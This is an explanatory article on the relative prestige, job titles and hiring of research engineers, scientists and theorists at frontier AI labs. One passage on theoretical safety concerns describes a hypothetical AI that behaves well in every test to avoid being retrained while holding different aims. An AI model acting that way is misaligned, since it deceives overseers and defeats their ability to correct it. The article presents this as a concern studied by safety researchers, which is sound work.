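# Prestige of research engineers over theorists in frontier AI labs

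## Research engineers, research scientists and theorists in a frontier AI lab

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Some of their technical staff build the systems that train a model and run experiments on it, while others work mainly by analysis, proof, prediction or conceptual argument. A common view is that builders and experimenters enjoy more prestige than theorists, and that this affects what the labs study and which safety warnings they act on. This view is hard to test because job titles do not reliably separate experimenters from theorists, and because respect, formal power and money often go to different people.

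### A large training run and who decides what runs

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first stage of training, thousands of chips adjust these parameters as the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a huge body of data. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described how the company divides the work of training. One group handles pre-training, which gives a model its knowledge of the world. Another handles reinforcement learning, which uses rewards for good answers to teach the model to reason with that knowledge. A third handles alignment and post-training, which shape how the finished model behaves.

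A full-size training run is too expensive to attempt without a forecast, so staff first train small models in the same way and extrapolate. For GPT-4, OpenAI used small runs to fit the constants a, b and c in the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the computation spent on training, L is the loss (the model's average error in predicting text), and c is the error that no amount of computation removes. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the curve closely predicted the final loss, even though the small runs used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Such preparation is slow and requires several specialties. Work on GPT-4.5 began about two years before launch, according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, a summary of a company podcast with three of the staff. Alex Paino led the machine learning side and worked on data, Amin Tootoonchian was responsible for systems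 and networks, and Daniel Selsam worked on data efficiency and algorithms.

Chen said in Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) that exploratory research at OpenAI uses more computing power than training the actual models. This gives whoever chooses the experiments much of the influence in the lab. At the time, Chen and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, reviewed and ranked about 300 projects every one to two months and allocated computing power accordingly. By June 2026, Chen was describing a narrower focus, with three to five large bets for each group and a flexible pool that managers could use for projects they believed in.

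Chen also told Latent Space that OpenAI's research managers are often the people who did the best research before, and that a researcher lower down can change the plan by bringing "cold hard evidence". That rule favors experimenters, who can produce such evidence, over people who have only an argument. But Chen's main example of a successful bet is OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which began when the existing approach was going well and colleagues asked why anyone would try another. Chen credits the conviction of Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, for getting the work started. So an idea without results could redirect the lab, at least when very senior people held it. All of this is one executive's description of one company, and executives have reason to make their labs sound attractive to recruits.

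### Three roles on one model

When a lab is preparing a model that must train for months across several clusters of chips, a research engineer might rewrite the software that saves and restores the state of the run, so that a broken chip delays training by minutes instead of days. OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-4.5. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Tootoonchian as saying that the team could not have trained the model on precisely the same software as GPT-4, and that it changed its approach to managing state.

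A research scientist on the same project thinks a different mixture of training data would help, trains a dozen small models with and without it, and shows that the loss falls faster with the new mixture. A theorist works out on paper how the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, has to shrink as the network's layers get wider so that settings chosen on a small model still work on the large one.

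In practice, the roles overlap. *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a short guide to the two titles, describes scientists as coming up with original ideas and engineers as setting up and running the experiments, but notes that on some teams there is no difference. In *The AI Roles Continuum*, Piskala (2026) similarly concluded from public job descriptions that research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists and machine learning engineers sit on one spectrum and share most of their skills.

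"Theorist" is missing from Piskala's list because it describes what a person produces rather than the post they hold. A theorist mainly produces analysis, proofs, predictions or conceptual arguments. Their job title may be research scientist, research engineer or Member of Technical Staff, a title some labs give to both engineers and researchers. This makes it hard to count how many theorists a lab employs.

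### Job titles and ways of knowing

Engineers and scientists have different job titles, while experimenters and theorists use different methods, and people often merge the two distinctions. An experimenter learns about a system by running it and measuring it, and a theorist by reasoning about it. The engineer with the broken chips and the scientist with the data mixture are both experimenters, despite their different titles.

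By title alone, research scientists have traditionally ranked above research engineers. *Research scientist vs. research engineer* says that scientists have more academic clout and, often, better pay. Labs have pushed against that ranking, partly by merging the titles. Chen told the Core Memory Podcast that a lab which elevates research science above engineering has "already lost the game", because a large model depends on many small gains in speed and numerical accuracy. The two kinds of work also overlap, as shown in the credits that OpenAI (2023) published for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Hyeonwoo Noh led pretraining research and Raul Puri led research engineering, but both are also listed under architecture research and distributed training infrastructure.

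The ranking of builders above theorists is therefore mainly a ranking of experiment above theory, and many highly regarded experimenters call themselves researchers. Chen's examples of excellent researchers include people who produce a stream of ideas, many of them bad, and people who execute a clear plan very well. Both kinds can prove their worth by running something that works. In an advertisement reproduced in *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem*, OpenAI seeks research scientists who aim to find simple, general ideas that "work well even at large scale". A theorem could lead to such an idea, but someone would still have to test it at scale.

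Theorists also study different things. Some want to know why deep learning works, and the learning-rate calculation belongs to their field. Others reason about the safety of future systems. A safety theorist studying the same model might ask whether rewarding answers that look honest to human graders will make the model honest or only better at looking honest. A lab can check the learning-rate result in days by training a few networks of different widths, but it may be unable to check an argument about a much stronger successor until that successor exists. If colleagues mainly respect measured results, safety theorists are likely to wait longest for respect.

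Sutton (2019) claims in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation, above all search and learning, have beaten methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. Advocates of experiment cite the essay because, if Sutton is right, a lab gains more from running larger systems and observing them than from working out in advance how a machine ought to think. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where the losing methods relied on human knowledge of the task. The essay does not discuss the mathematical study of learning itself, which is a different activity from building such knowledge into programs.

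### Standing, authority and pay

Standing is the respect and deference that colleagues give a person. Authority is the formal right to make decisions, such as approving a run, assigning staff or spending a budget. Pay is salary and shares. Researchers care about all three when they choose an employer. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) lists compensation, access to computing power, influence over what the company builds, and status as factors in that choice.

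In his last year at OpenAI, Sutskever had prestige but did not control resources. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and he led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got it.

Seniority does not guarantee standing either. The Financial Times quoted a senior OpenAI employee who had "always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". *All at One Company*, a 2026 newsletter article, describes senior people who left management posts elsewhere to become Members of Technical Staff at Anthropic. According to the article, they gave up their teams and budgets but kept their pay, with base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $405,000 before shares. The article calls the plain title "the prestige track",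 though this is the writer's judgment and no poll of Anthropic's staff supports it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, spent most of the time writing code, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, a July 2026 organization chart for The Information that listed Brockman among powerful people who do not appear immediately at the top. By late August, Brockman was running daily operations, according to reporting by The Verge cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman*. Yet that spring, employees with no formal say had opposed the president's political spending and won a concession. Brockman and Anna Brockman had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political action committee. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff pressed the company about its links to the committee at a tense meeting in May, and that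 OpenAI published a post distancing itself on June 1. Lovely (2026), *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, gives the same account, drawing on internal messages.

Protests like this probably depend more on the scarcity of skilled technical staff than on anyone's personal standing. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist argues that labs cannot easily replace the few people able to build a leading model, which gives technical staff unusual informal power. The commentary concedes that executives still control training budgets. A theorist whose work no one thinks essential to the next model would have less of this bargaining power, however brilliant colleagues thought the theorist was.

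### Theoretical and demonstrated safety concerns

A theoretical safety concern is a warning based on an argument about what a system would do, with no experiment yet showing it. One example involves an AI system that is much better at predicting its overseers than they are at predicting it. If its aims differed from theirs, and it understood that they would retrain it if they found out, behaving well in every test would serve its aims. The overseers could then learn nothing from a perfect test record about what it would do later. A critic can attack any of these steps, for example by doubting that training produces stable aims at all, or that a system could recognize every test. Nobody can settle the matter by testing a present-day model, because the argument concerns a system that outmatches the people testing it.

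A demonstrated concern is a warning backed by a measured result on an existing model. For example, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that post-training damaged GPT-4's calibration, the match between how confident the model is in an answer and how often it is right. Anyone with access to the versions from before and after post-training can repeat the measurements, and a manager can set a target for improvement.

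Demonstrating a theoretical concern takes the right experiment and the computing power to run it, and the theorist who raised the concern may control neither. The speaker's position also affects how much attention a concern gets, regardless of the grounds for it. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) treated the statement as news, though the same opinion from a new hire would hardly have made a headline.

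### What kinds of evidence exist

Labs publish little about how their staff regard one another, so most of the evidence is indirect. Job advertisements are the easiest evidence to get. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) used them to infer company strategy, because hiring pages are public while strategies are secret. Advertisements show what a company wants from applicants, but they can be out of date. *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* noted in August 2025 that OpenAI's research scientist advertisement had not changed since March 2023.

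Interviews, memoirs and press accounts describe daily life more closely, but what they report depends on who is talking. In the Financial Times story *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, for example, an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's research said the company now treats language models as an engineering problem and that original "blue-sky research" is hard to do there. Chen replied that foundational research still takes most of the computing power and investment. An outsider cannot tell who is right without knowing what each counts as research.

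Frontier labs appear to make some time for speculation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with staff at labs and universities about AI systems that improve AI. Every participant from a frontier company said that people there regularly discussed the possibility and that the company encouraged it. One participant contrasted this with academia, where people might lose funding for such talk.

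Public disputes are rarer, but in July 2025 Elon Musk announced that xAI was dropping "researcher" and "engineer" as separate labels, saying they disguised "a two-tier engineering system", NDTV reported. Because the announcement mainly reflects Musk's own view, it is weak evidence of how xAI's engineers felt.

No published survey appears to have measured the standing of theorists and engineers inside frontier labs. The closest is *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, for which Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) collected 796 complete responses from AI workers and students between November 2023 and March 2024, including 67 from Google DeepMind. They asked whether respondents felt that colleagues valued their perspective and whether they thought their pay was fair, but compared the answers by demographic group and employer, not between engineers and theorists. *Subjective Experience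 in AI Systems* (2025) lets respondents identify themselves as research scientists or research engineers, but it is about their beliefs on AI consciousness. James-Hartree, in *"Prestige Tax"* (April 2026), asked junior staff at AI safety organizations to fill in a four-minute questionnaire on rank and keeping silent, but no results appear to be public.

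## How engineers gained standing and labs merged their job titles

When Greg Brockman helped found OpenAI in 2015, he expected scientists with doctorates to come up with the ideas and test them, with some engineering along the way. He recalled this in *#define AI Engineer* (2025), an on-stage interview with swyx. Brockman was a strong programmer and had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. In *#define CTO OpenAI*, a blog post about that period, he wrote that the founders still needed "an AI technical visionary", someone with the right intuition and ideas.

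This view was common at the time. For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Work (2016) interviewed 12 machine learning researchers at companies and universities, all of whom had doctorates. This is weak evidence, because Work sought out researchers and let interviewees recommend one another. But it fits the traditional ranking of scientists above engineers, which at least one leading lab kept until about 2020.

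### DeepMind's scientists and the first GPT models

In 2018 Richard Ngo joined DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought in 2014, and in 2021 he moved to OpenAI. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) describes DeepMind's most senior people as scientists with strong views about which algorithms and insights would move AI forward. He names David Silver and Demis Hassabis, who held almost all the executive power.

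The few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, mostly believed that it would need a body, at least a simulated one. One team worked on a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which agents would hunt and eat each other, repeating parts of evolution. Ngo doubts that anything came of it. Even the language research that Ngo remembers from 2018 and 2019 took place in game-like settings, where researchers trained virtual characters to follow instructions.

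During the same years, OpenAI built its early language models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. According to Ngo, DeepMind paid them relatively little attention because they owed more to engineering than to new scientific insight.

Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, set up the Gaia team to work on AGI, and some employees nicknamed it the "danger team". It consisted mostly of research engineers because too few research scientists wanted to work on the subject. Scientists could apparently turn down a co-founder's project that did not interest them. Ngo does not say whether engineers had less freedom to refuse or were keener on AGI.

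DeepMind changed course after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving knew that OpenAI had already developed models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, but he could not tell his new colleagues outright. He urged them to catch up, and he reproduced for them a paper he had written at OpenAI called "Language Is Enough". Hassabis thought language had limited value to a machine without "grounding", a connection between words and the things they refer to. Irving replied that text stores the knowledge of people who are themselves grounded, so the problem was smaller than it looked.

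In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led development of Sparrow, a chat model trained on human judgments of its answers. Hassabis later said he had expected that training method to fail because it "seemed too easy".

Irving persuaded DeepMind with an argument. His paper made a claim about what text contains, and he could not show his colleagues the unreleased models that supported it. The scientists he opposed also had a theory, which predicted that intelligence needs grounding. One theory therefore replaced another, rather than engineering defeating theory, though Irving had worked at the lab with the larger models.

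Another episode in Ngo's account supports this reading. In 2019 Jan Leike, who worked at DeepMind and had not yet worked at OpenAI, told the safety team in a talk that AGI might be about six years away, based on similar intuitions about scale. Ngo got the impression that almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg was sympathetic. Ngo now thinks Leike was wrong about the date but right that progress would be faster than nearly everyone expected. Irving may have succeeded where Leike did not because Irving came from the rival lab, but he was also asking for something more concrete, a language model rather than a belief about timing.

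OpenAI's turn to scale also began with a few people's convictions. GPT-1 was mainly the project of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed to enlarge it into GPT-2 and then GPT-3, and led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips. Around 2018 he had written a long, unreleased internal document arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. Unlike DeepMind's approach, testing this idea required a great deal of engineering and very little new theory of intelligence, so people who could make 10,000 chips work together became essential.

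Ngo was present for part of this history but wrote about it years later, and he qualifies some details with "if I recall correctly". He also argues in the essay that researchers who joined labs to make AI safe ended up speeding up its development. Irving was one of those researchers, so Ngo has a reason to put him at the center of the story. Mallaby also puts him there in his book, but no one has published DeepMind's internal records of the decision.

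### Engineers and researchers at early OpenAI

In *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, Brockman called valuing research and engineering equally a founding principle of OpenAI, because the company wanted to build working systems and needed both. At the time, a quarter of the staff relied mainly on software skills and a quarter mainly on machine learning skills. Moving from engineering to machine learning was still hard. Brockman dreamed of becoming a machine learning expert for OpenAI's first three years but made little progress. He decided that the biggest obstacle was having to accept being a beginner again.

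Engineers and researchers also disagreed about how to write software. Engineers organize large programs around interfaces, which are agreements about what one part of a program will do for another. If a billing program gets the correct customer balance from another part, its author doesn't need to know how that part calculated it. Brockman said in *#define AI Engineer* that engineers brought this habit to OpenAI and expected researchers to leave alone the code behind an interface.

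Researchers had a good reason to refuse. Mistakes in ordinary software often produce an error message or a crash, but a mistake in training code, such as pairing some images with the wrong labels, may only make the model slightly worse, without any sign of a fault. When an experiment disappoints, a researcher therefore cannot tell a bad idea from a hidden bug without understanding all the code. Unless an interface was extremely reliable, researchers felt responsible for everything behind it.

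On one early project the engineers wrote the code and then everyone debated each line. Brockman thought the project would never make progress at that pace, so he joined it and instead brought about five ideas at a time. Someone from the research side would tell him that four were bad, which left him one to build. He said that was all he wanted. He now tells engineers who join OpenAI that they need "technical humility", meaning they should listen and assume they are missing something until they understand why the system works as it does, and only then change its design.

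In this story, the researcher can veto the engineer's ideas. Brockman submitted his ideas for approval even though, as a co-founder, he had far more formal authority than most of the people judging them. He still had a good deal of influence, because he chose which five ideas to put forward and could build the one that was approved without defending every line. The researcher's power came from knowing how training runs go wrong, which an engineer could learn in time.

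Brockman gave similar advice in 2022. His post *It's time to become an ML engineer* is best known for the claim that great engineers can contribute as much to future progress as great researchers. He also wrote there that the engineers who succeed in machine learning don't push solutions that others resist until they have built enough intuition to be sure. All of this comes from the company's most prominent engineer, in posts and talks that also served to recruit engineers. No researcher's version of the five-ideas story appears to be public.

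### Why larger systems raised the value of engineering

Brockman traces the value of engineering back to AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. Alex Krizhevsky had written unusually fast code for running one kind of network on graphics chips. Brockman says some people in the same laboratory felt sorry for him because he had applied it only to an unimportant set of images. Sutskever, who worked with him, saw that they should use it on ImageNet. Sutskever needed Krizhevsky's code to test this idea, and the code might have stayed a curiosity if he had not suggested it.

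As models grew, the engineering side of that partnership became much harder. GPT-3 needed 10,000 chips. In Stratechery's September 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, came from the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. With that many chips, some will fail during the run, so a researcher with an excellent idea depends on colleagues who can keep the rest working. That dependence probably raised engineers' standing more than any declaration of equality did.

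It also means engineers' standing could fall again. In the 2025 interview, Brockman argued that scaling up a nearly unchanged design had given OpenAI a well-defined engineering problem for some years. But he said the limits of the algorithms were starting to matter more, and basic research was coming back. His example was reinforcement learning. When staff first talked to GPT-4, it was fluent but unreliable, and they concluded that a model that had learned about the world only from text needed a different way of learning. If Brockman is right, engineers gain most when a lab knows what to build but has trouble building it, and researchers gain when the existing method stops producing improvements.

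Neither swing does much to raise the standing of people who work by proof. Brockman had wanted to be a mathematician and work on problems that might take centuries to become useful, but he gave this up after learning to program. He told the audience that when a mathematician writes down an obscure proof, "three people will ever care", whereas a program can help everyone even if only three people ever read its code. He was partly joking, and was explaining only his own choice of career, but his remarks show how a co-founder of a leading lab could respect research and still find theory unrewarding.

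### One title for all technical staff

OpenAI and Anthropic are among the labs that give researchers and engineers the same title, Member of Technical Staff. Both companies argue that the boundary between research and engineering has become fluid, according to The Hans India's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk's Plan to Merge Research*. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, used the same title for scientists and engineers for much of the twentieth century.

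A shared title has practical advantages. An engineer who has built the software for an experiment can design the next one without applying for a scientist's post. A manager can move people between projects without seeming to promote or demote them. An applicant without a doctorate does not see a separate, higher-ranking job that seems to require one.

Anthropic goes further in *Research Engineer, RSP Evaluations (Autonomy)*, an advertisement for someone to test whether models have dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves without permission. The company writes that it does not "have boundaries between engineering and research" and that it expects all technical staff to contribute to both as needed. The job involves both, since the person hired would help decide what to measure, build the test environments and run the tests. But Anthropic still used separate titles, calling the post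 "Research Engineer" and describing "research leads" who collaborate with engineers.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, also started with a mixture. That November Fortune (2023) listed Igor Babuschkin and Ross Nordeen as members of the technical staff and Christian Szegedy as an AI researcher. Szegedy had previously been a staff research scientist at Google, and Toby Pohlen a staff research engineer at DeepMind. "Staff" is a seniority grade, so Google's labs had been using the same grade name for both occupations. A company can evidently keep two titles and still let engineers rise as high as scientists, at least on paper.

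### Musk and LeCun on the word "researcher"

On July 29, 2025, the xAI employee Aditya Gupta posted on X that the company was looking for "researchers and engineers" to expand its reinforcement learning systems using feedback from users. NDTV reported that the job listing was for an "AI engineer and researcher". Musk replied publicly to Gupta, announcing that xAI was dropping the two labels. He wrote that there were "only engineers" and that "researcher" was a relic. xAI then changed the listing to say "engineer". Landymore, writing in Futurism, thought Musk had humiliated an employee over a harmless phrase.

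Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared Musk's post on LinkedIn and argued against it. In his reply, quoted by The Hans India, he wrote that a company risks "killing breakthrough innovation" if it makes no distinction between research and engineering and judges researchers and engineers by the same criteria. He argued that research explores new principles over long periods, while engineering aims at practical products in the shorter term, so breakthroughs need teams with "a long horizon and minimal constraints from product development and management". His examples were Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC, the laboratory that developed much of the modern personal computer.

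Musk objected to the title "researcher" because he thought it marked some engineers as better than others. LeCun was worried about evaluation, since someone who spends three years on an idea that fails may have done good research but has delivered nothing by a product engineer's standards. A company could satisfy both men by giving everyone the same title and judging long-term work by separate rules. Bell Labs, which LeCun used as an example, had a single title.

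The recent history of AI gives each side some support. DeepMind's senior scientists had the kind of freedom LeCun recommends, and they overlooked the early GPT models. But those models used the transformer, a network design that OpenAI's engineers could scale up only because researchers at Google had invented it and published it in 2017.

LeCun (2026) has since conceded, in a May 2026 post on X, that engineers and scientists can both be called researchers, and that many people can do both, since these are "activities, not identities". He wrote that an engineer tries several solutions to a given problem and stops when one is good enough, whereas a scientist asks new questions, compares new solutions and writes about them, using methods sound enough that peers will not sneer. He still held that most new products depend on science and technology from two to twenty years earlier. But he describes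 a scientist as someone who proposes and compares solutions, so his defense of science does not obviously cover a person who only proves theorems or argues about systems that no one has built.

Both men had interests at stake. Musk was recruiting engineers, and LeCun had built his career on long-term research and later founded his own company, AMI Labs.

### What a shared title leaves alone

Changing job titles does not change who chooses the projects. Chen and Pachocki could have ranked OpenAI's projects the same way whatever titles the staff held. Hassabis's influence at DeepMind came from running the company and from his scientific reputation. Even if he had shared a title with every engineer there, they would still have had to persuade him if he doubted the value of language models.

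Pay can also differ under a shared title. Anthropic advertised the research engineer post at $320,000 to $485,000 a year and said that an applicant's place in that range would depend on its "internal performance ladders". Past experience, relevant education and performance in interviews or a work trial all counted. Two research engineers' salaries could therefore differ by $165,000 before shares, and a doctorate might account for part of the gap. A shared title can also make such differences harder for colleagues to notice.

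Reputation is the hardest of the three to change by decree. xAI used the title "member of technical staff" in 2023, but two years later an employee there still thought of applicants as researchers and engineers. Brockman's company has a single title, yet he still talks about people "from the research side". In the 2025 interview, swyx said that many engineers see researchers earning millions of dollars and wonder how to contribute as much. People also keep some of the status of their old jobs when they move, because former colleagues and the press remember who was a research scientist at Google.

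Events at xAI after July 2025 do not settle whether abolishing the title "researcher" did any harm. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that half of the founding team had left by February 2026. The company had also lost its general counsel, chief financial officer and head of product engineering. Lawyers and product engineers had not held the research title, so their departures point to wider troubles. Techzine's *Former Meta AI chief calls Musk's xAI a failure* reported that all the founders had left and that xAI had become part of SpaceX. LeCun blamed Musk's treatment of the earlier team and said Musk would now find it very difficult to hire top people in AI. He did not mention job titles in the remarks Techzine quotes.

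### Job titles in late 2026

The labs have not settled on one system of job titles. Anthropic still uses Member of Technical Staff as its general title, while job descriptions across the industry still distinguish research scientists from research engineers. Musk's rule that everyone is an engineer remains the exception.

Engineers' work is changing faster than their job titles. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that software engineers are becoming something like directors, who supply the vision, judgment and feedback while AI writes the code. He found the shift difficult because he had loved writing code. An engineer who spends the day choosing what to try and judging the results is doing much of what OpenAI's researchers did when they rejected four of Brockman's five ideas.

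In the same interview, Stratechery's interviewer described OpenAI's philosophy as basing decisions on "empirical evidence, not theorizing about the future". Brockman did not dispute the description and went on to discuss how much the company had grown.

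## What frontier labs look for when they hire

Hiring determines which theorists have a chance to earn their colleagues' respect inside a lab. Large labs usually advertise a job, review résumés, and then give applicants a skills test and several interviews. References also count, and some AI safety organizations want a trial period. Outsiders can see what the labs ask for from their advertisements and published advice to applicants, but the labs don't publish candidates' scores or say whom they turned down.

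### How many openings are in research

In early March 2026, research made up 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, according to a count by Denain and Hutcheson for the research group Epoch AI. The largest category at both companies was sales and related work, such as helping customers use AI. Its share had grown within a year from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI.

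These figures cover job openings, not staff. One posting for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none, and a fast-growing lab can hire more researchers than before while the share of its openings that are for researchers falls.

Google DeepMind advertises a different mix of jobs. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article whose author sorted postings with the help of Claude Code, puts research at 36 percent of DeepMind's openings. DeepMind needs few salespeople because Google's existing sales organization sells its models, which explains part of the gap. The author found only seven research postings across ten research teams at OpenAI, and suggested that the teams might be full, or that the company might be recruiting privately or have shifted its focus to products. Private recruitment matters for theorists because a lab can contact a particular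 well-known theorist directly, without advertising a job.

The labs also want experienced people. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that technical postings at American labs required an average of 5.5 years of work experience, against 1.6 at Chinese labs. Among postings that gave a figure, the averages were 5.5 and 3.4 years. An engineer can get that experience at any large software company, but a mathematician who has just finished a doctorate may have none unless the lab counts the doctorate.

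None of these counts separates theory from experiment. For that, one has to read what the advertisements ask applicants to do.

### Advertisements for engineers and researchers

Anthropic keeps one general job advertisement permanently open, titled *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens*. The first requirement is "significant software engineering experience", but the only requirement for machine learning is an interest in learning more. The sample projects include speeding up part of a model and spreading a training job over thousands of chips. An engineer can therefore join and learn research on the job, but Anthropic doesn't offer theorists the same chance to learn engineering.

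Anthropic sets a higher academic requirement in its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* listing, where the qualifications include a master's degree or doctorate and strong software skills. It says successful candidates see research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin". Lower on the same page, however, it states that a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience is enough, so the higher requirement may not be firm.

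OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* listing describes a job building the tests and practice environments that shape the company's AI agents. OpenAI wants "research taste and engineering execution", which it describes as the ability to take a vague problem with a model's behavior, form a hypothesis, build the software to test it, run the model, analyze the result and decide what to do next. A theorist might be very good at forming the hypothesis and interpreting the result, but would also have to build the software and run the model.

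### Advertisements for alignment roles

In its job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic seeks people who want to "build and run elegant and thorough machine learning experiments", although alignment teams might seem more likely to hire theorists because many of their worries concern systems that do not exist yet. Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, but only some familiarity with AI safety research. It also describes AI research as "an empirical science" that has as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science.

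These requirements have been stable. An earlier version from 2024, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, has the same six core requirements. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment*, which a job board posted on June 30, 2026, has the same opening line about experiments.

OpenAI puts slightly more emphasis on mathematics. For its *Researcher, Alignment Science* role, it asks for hands-on experience with large models and excellent engineering skills, but also for "mathematical rigor", and it accepts success in mathematics contests as evidence of problem-solving ability. The rigor has a practical purpose, since in the same line OpenAI asks for people who can turn ambiguous questions into "measurable experiments". Similarly, the team in *Researcher, Alignment* focuses on "risks that we can quantify". Arguments about future systems that no one can yet measure would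 be hard to fit into that description.

A third OpenAI advertisement, for a *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, comes closest to hiring someone to work on theoretical concerns. The role is for a senior researcher who will build worst-case demonstrations that make the risks of misaligned AI "concrete for stakeholders". The team then turns those demonstrations into repeatable tests. The job involves conceptual thinking, because somebody first has to work out what might go wrong and why. But applicants qualify through experience in attacking systems, a record of research and ease with large codebases, and a doctorate is optional.

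Google DeepMind's safety team combines theory and engineering differently. *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires three years in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, team members Farquhar and Shah (2026) told prospective researchers that they too must be "fairly skilled" engineers. But they also described the team's work as "driven more by conceptual arguments" about future systems, because they expect much of the work on current systems not to carry over to dangerous future ones. They think this sets the team apart from the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI.

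Farquhar and Shah admit that the approach has probably made the team late to useful work on present-day models. Still, their team shows that a lab can choose projects based on theory while requiring engineering skill from the people who carry them out. The hiring balance also changes with the team's needs. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its first batch of safety hiring that year would favor engineers and that it expected later hiring to be more evenly split.

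### A role that asks for theory

The clearest exception is Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026), an opening in London that closed in March. The researcher would study how AI might develop after it reaches human-level ability, and what hard limits it might meet. DeepMind asked for a doctorate, publications and a record of "formalizing challenging problems" and of theoretical analysis, but did not list software engineering as a requirement.

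One of the listed specialties was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent considers every computable explanation of what it has observed so far, gives simpler explanations more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so expertise in it is theoretical. But the person hired would also have to run experiments on current systems, and DeepMind wanted candidates with past empirical projects as well as analysis.

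DeepMind's other scientist posts also ask for more than engineering. An undated copy of Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Alignment* describes a team that starts by "understanding and forecasting risks" and then tests possible remedies. *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) requires a doctorate or equivalent experience and two years of leading a research agenda. This fits Ngo's description of DeepMind as a lab where scientists held the senior posts, though a few advertisements cannot show how many theorists it employs.

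### What safety teams told MATS

MATS, a program that pairs junior AI safety researchers with mentors, has twice asked employers what kinds of people they need. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, its May 2024 report by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, policy experts and others. It sorts researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimentalists who work fast and use each result to choose the next experiment. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

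Safety teams at frontier labs most wanted Iterators, followed by Amplifiers. Few organizations of any kind showed much interest in Connectors, although most would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of ideas. In a comment under the report, one of its authors recalled that many interviewees had wanted about 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

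Most Connectors can design and run experiments themselves, so demand for people who only write proofs or arguments was presumably lower still. yams and colleagues write in a footnote that there were few opportunities in theoretical safety research that does not build on current kinds of AI.

Interviewees at the labs wanted Iterators for practical reasons. Their teams had a large backlog of experiments, as well as questions nobody had yet turned into experiments. A new Iterator would shorten the backlog rather than lengthen it, as a new Connector might well do. They also wanted Iterators because the labs' codebases are so large that many developers "risk drowning" in them, and well-written code saves time for everyone who later builds on it.

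Small safety organizations had a different reason for not hiring Connectors. Most had formed around one Connector's vision and did not need a second Connector. Some interviewees also doubted the quality of Connectors' ideas, and one complained about "idea guys". MATS was receiving many applications from would-be Connectors, so their poor prospects partly reflected a surplus of beginners.

Readers of the report raised two objections. One reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Existing organizations may need few Connectors even if the field needs many more to start new ones. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that managers were the team's most important hire and that the report undervalued research engineers. The team member added that one of the team's papers would have been impossible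 without engineers. These comments cast doubt on the top of the ranking but are not evidence that Connectors belonged higher.

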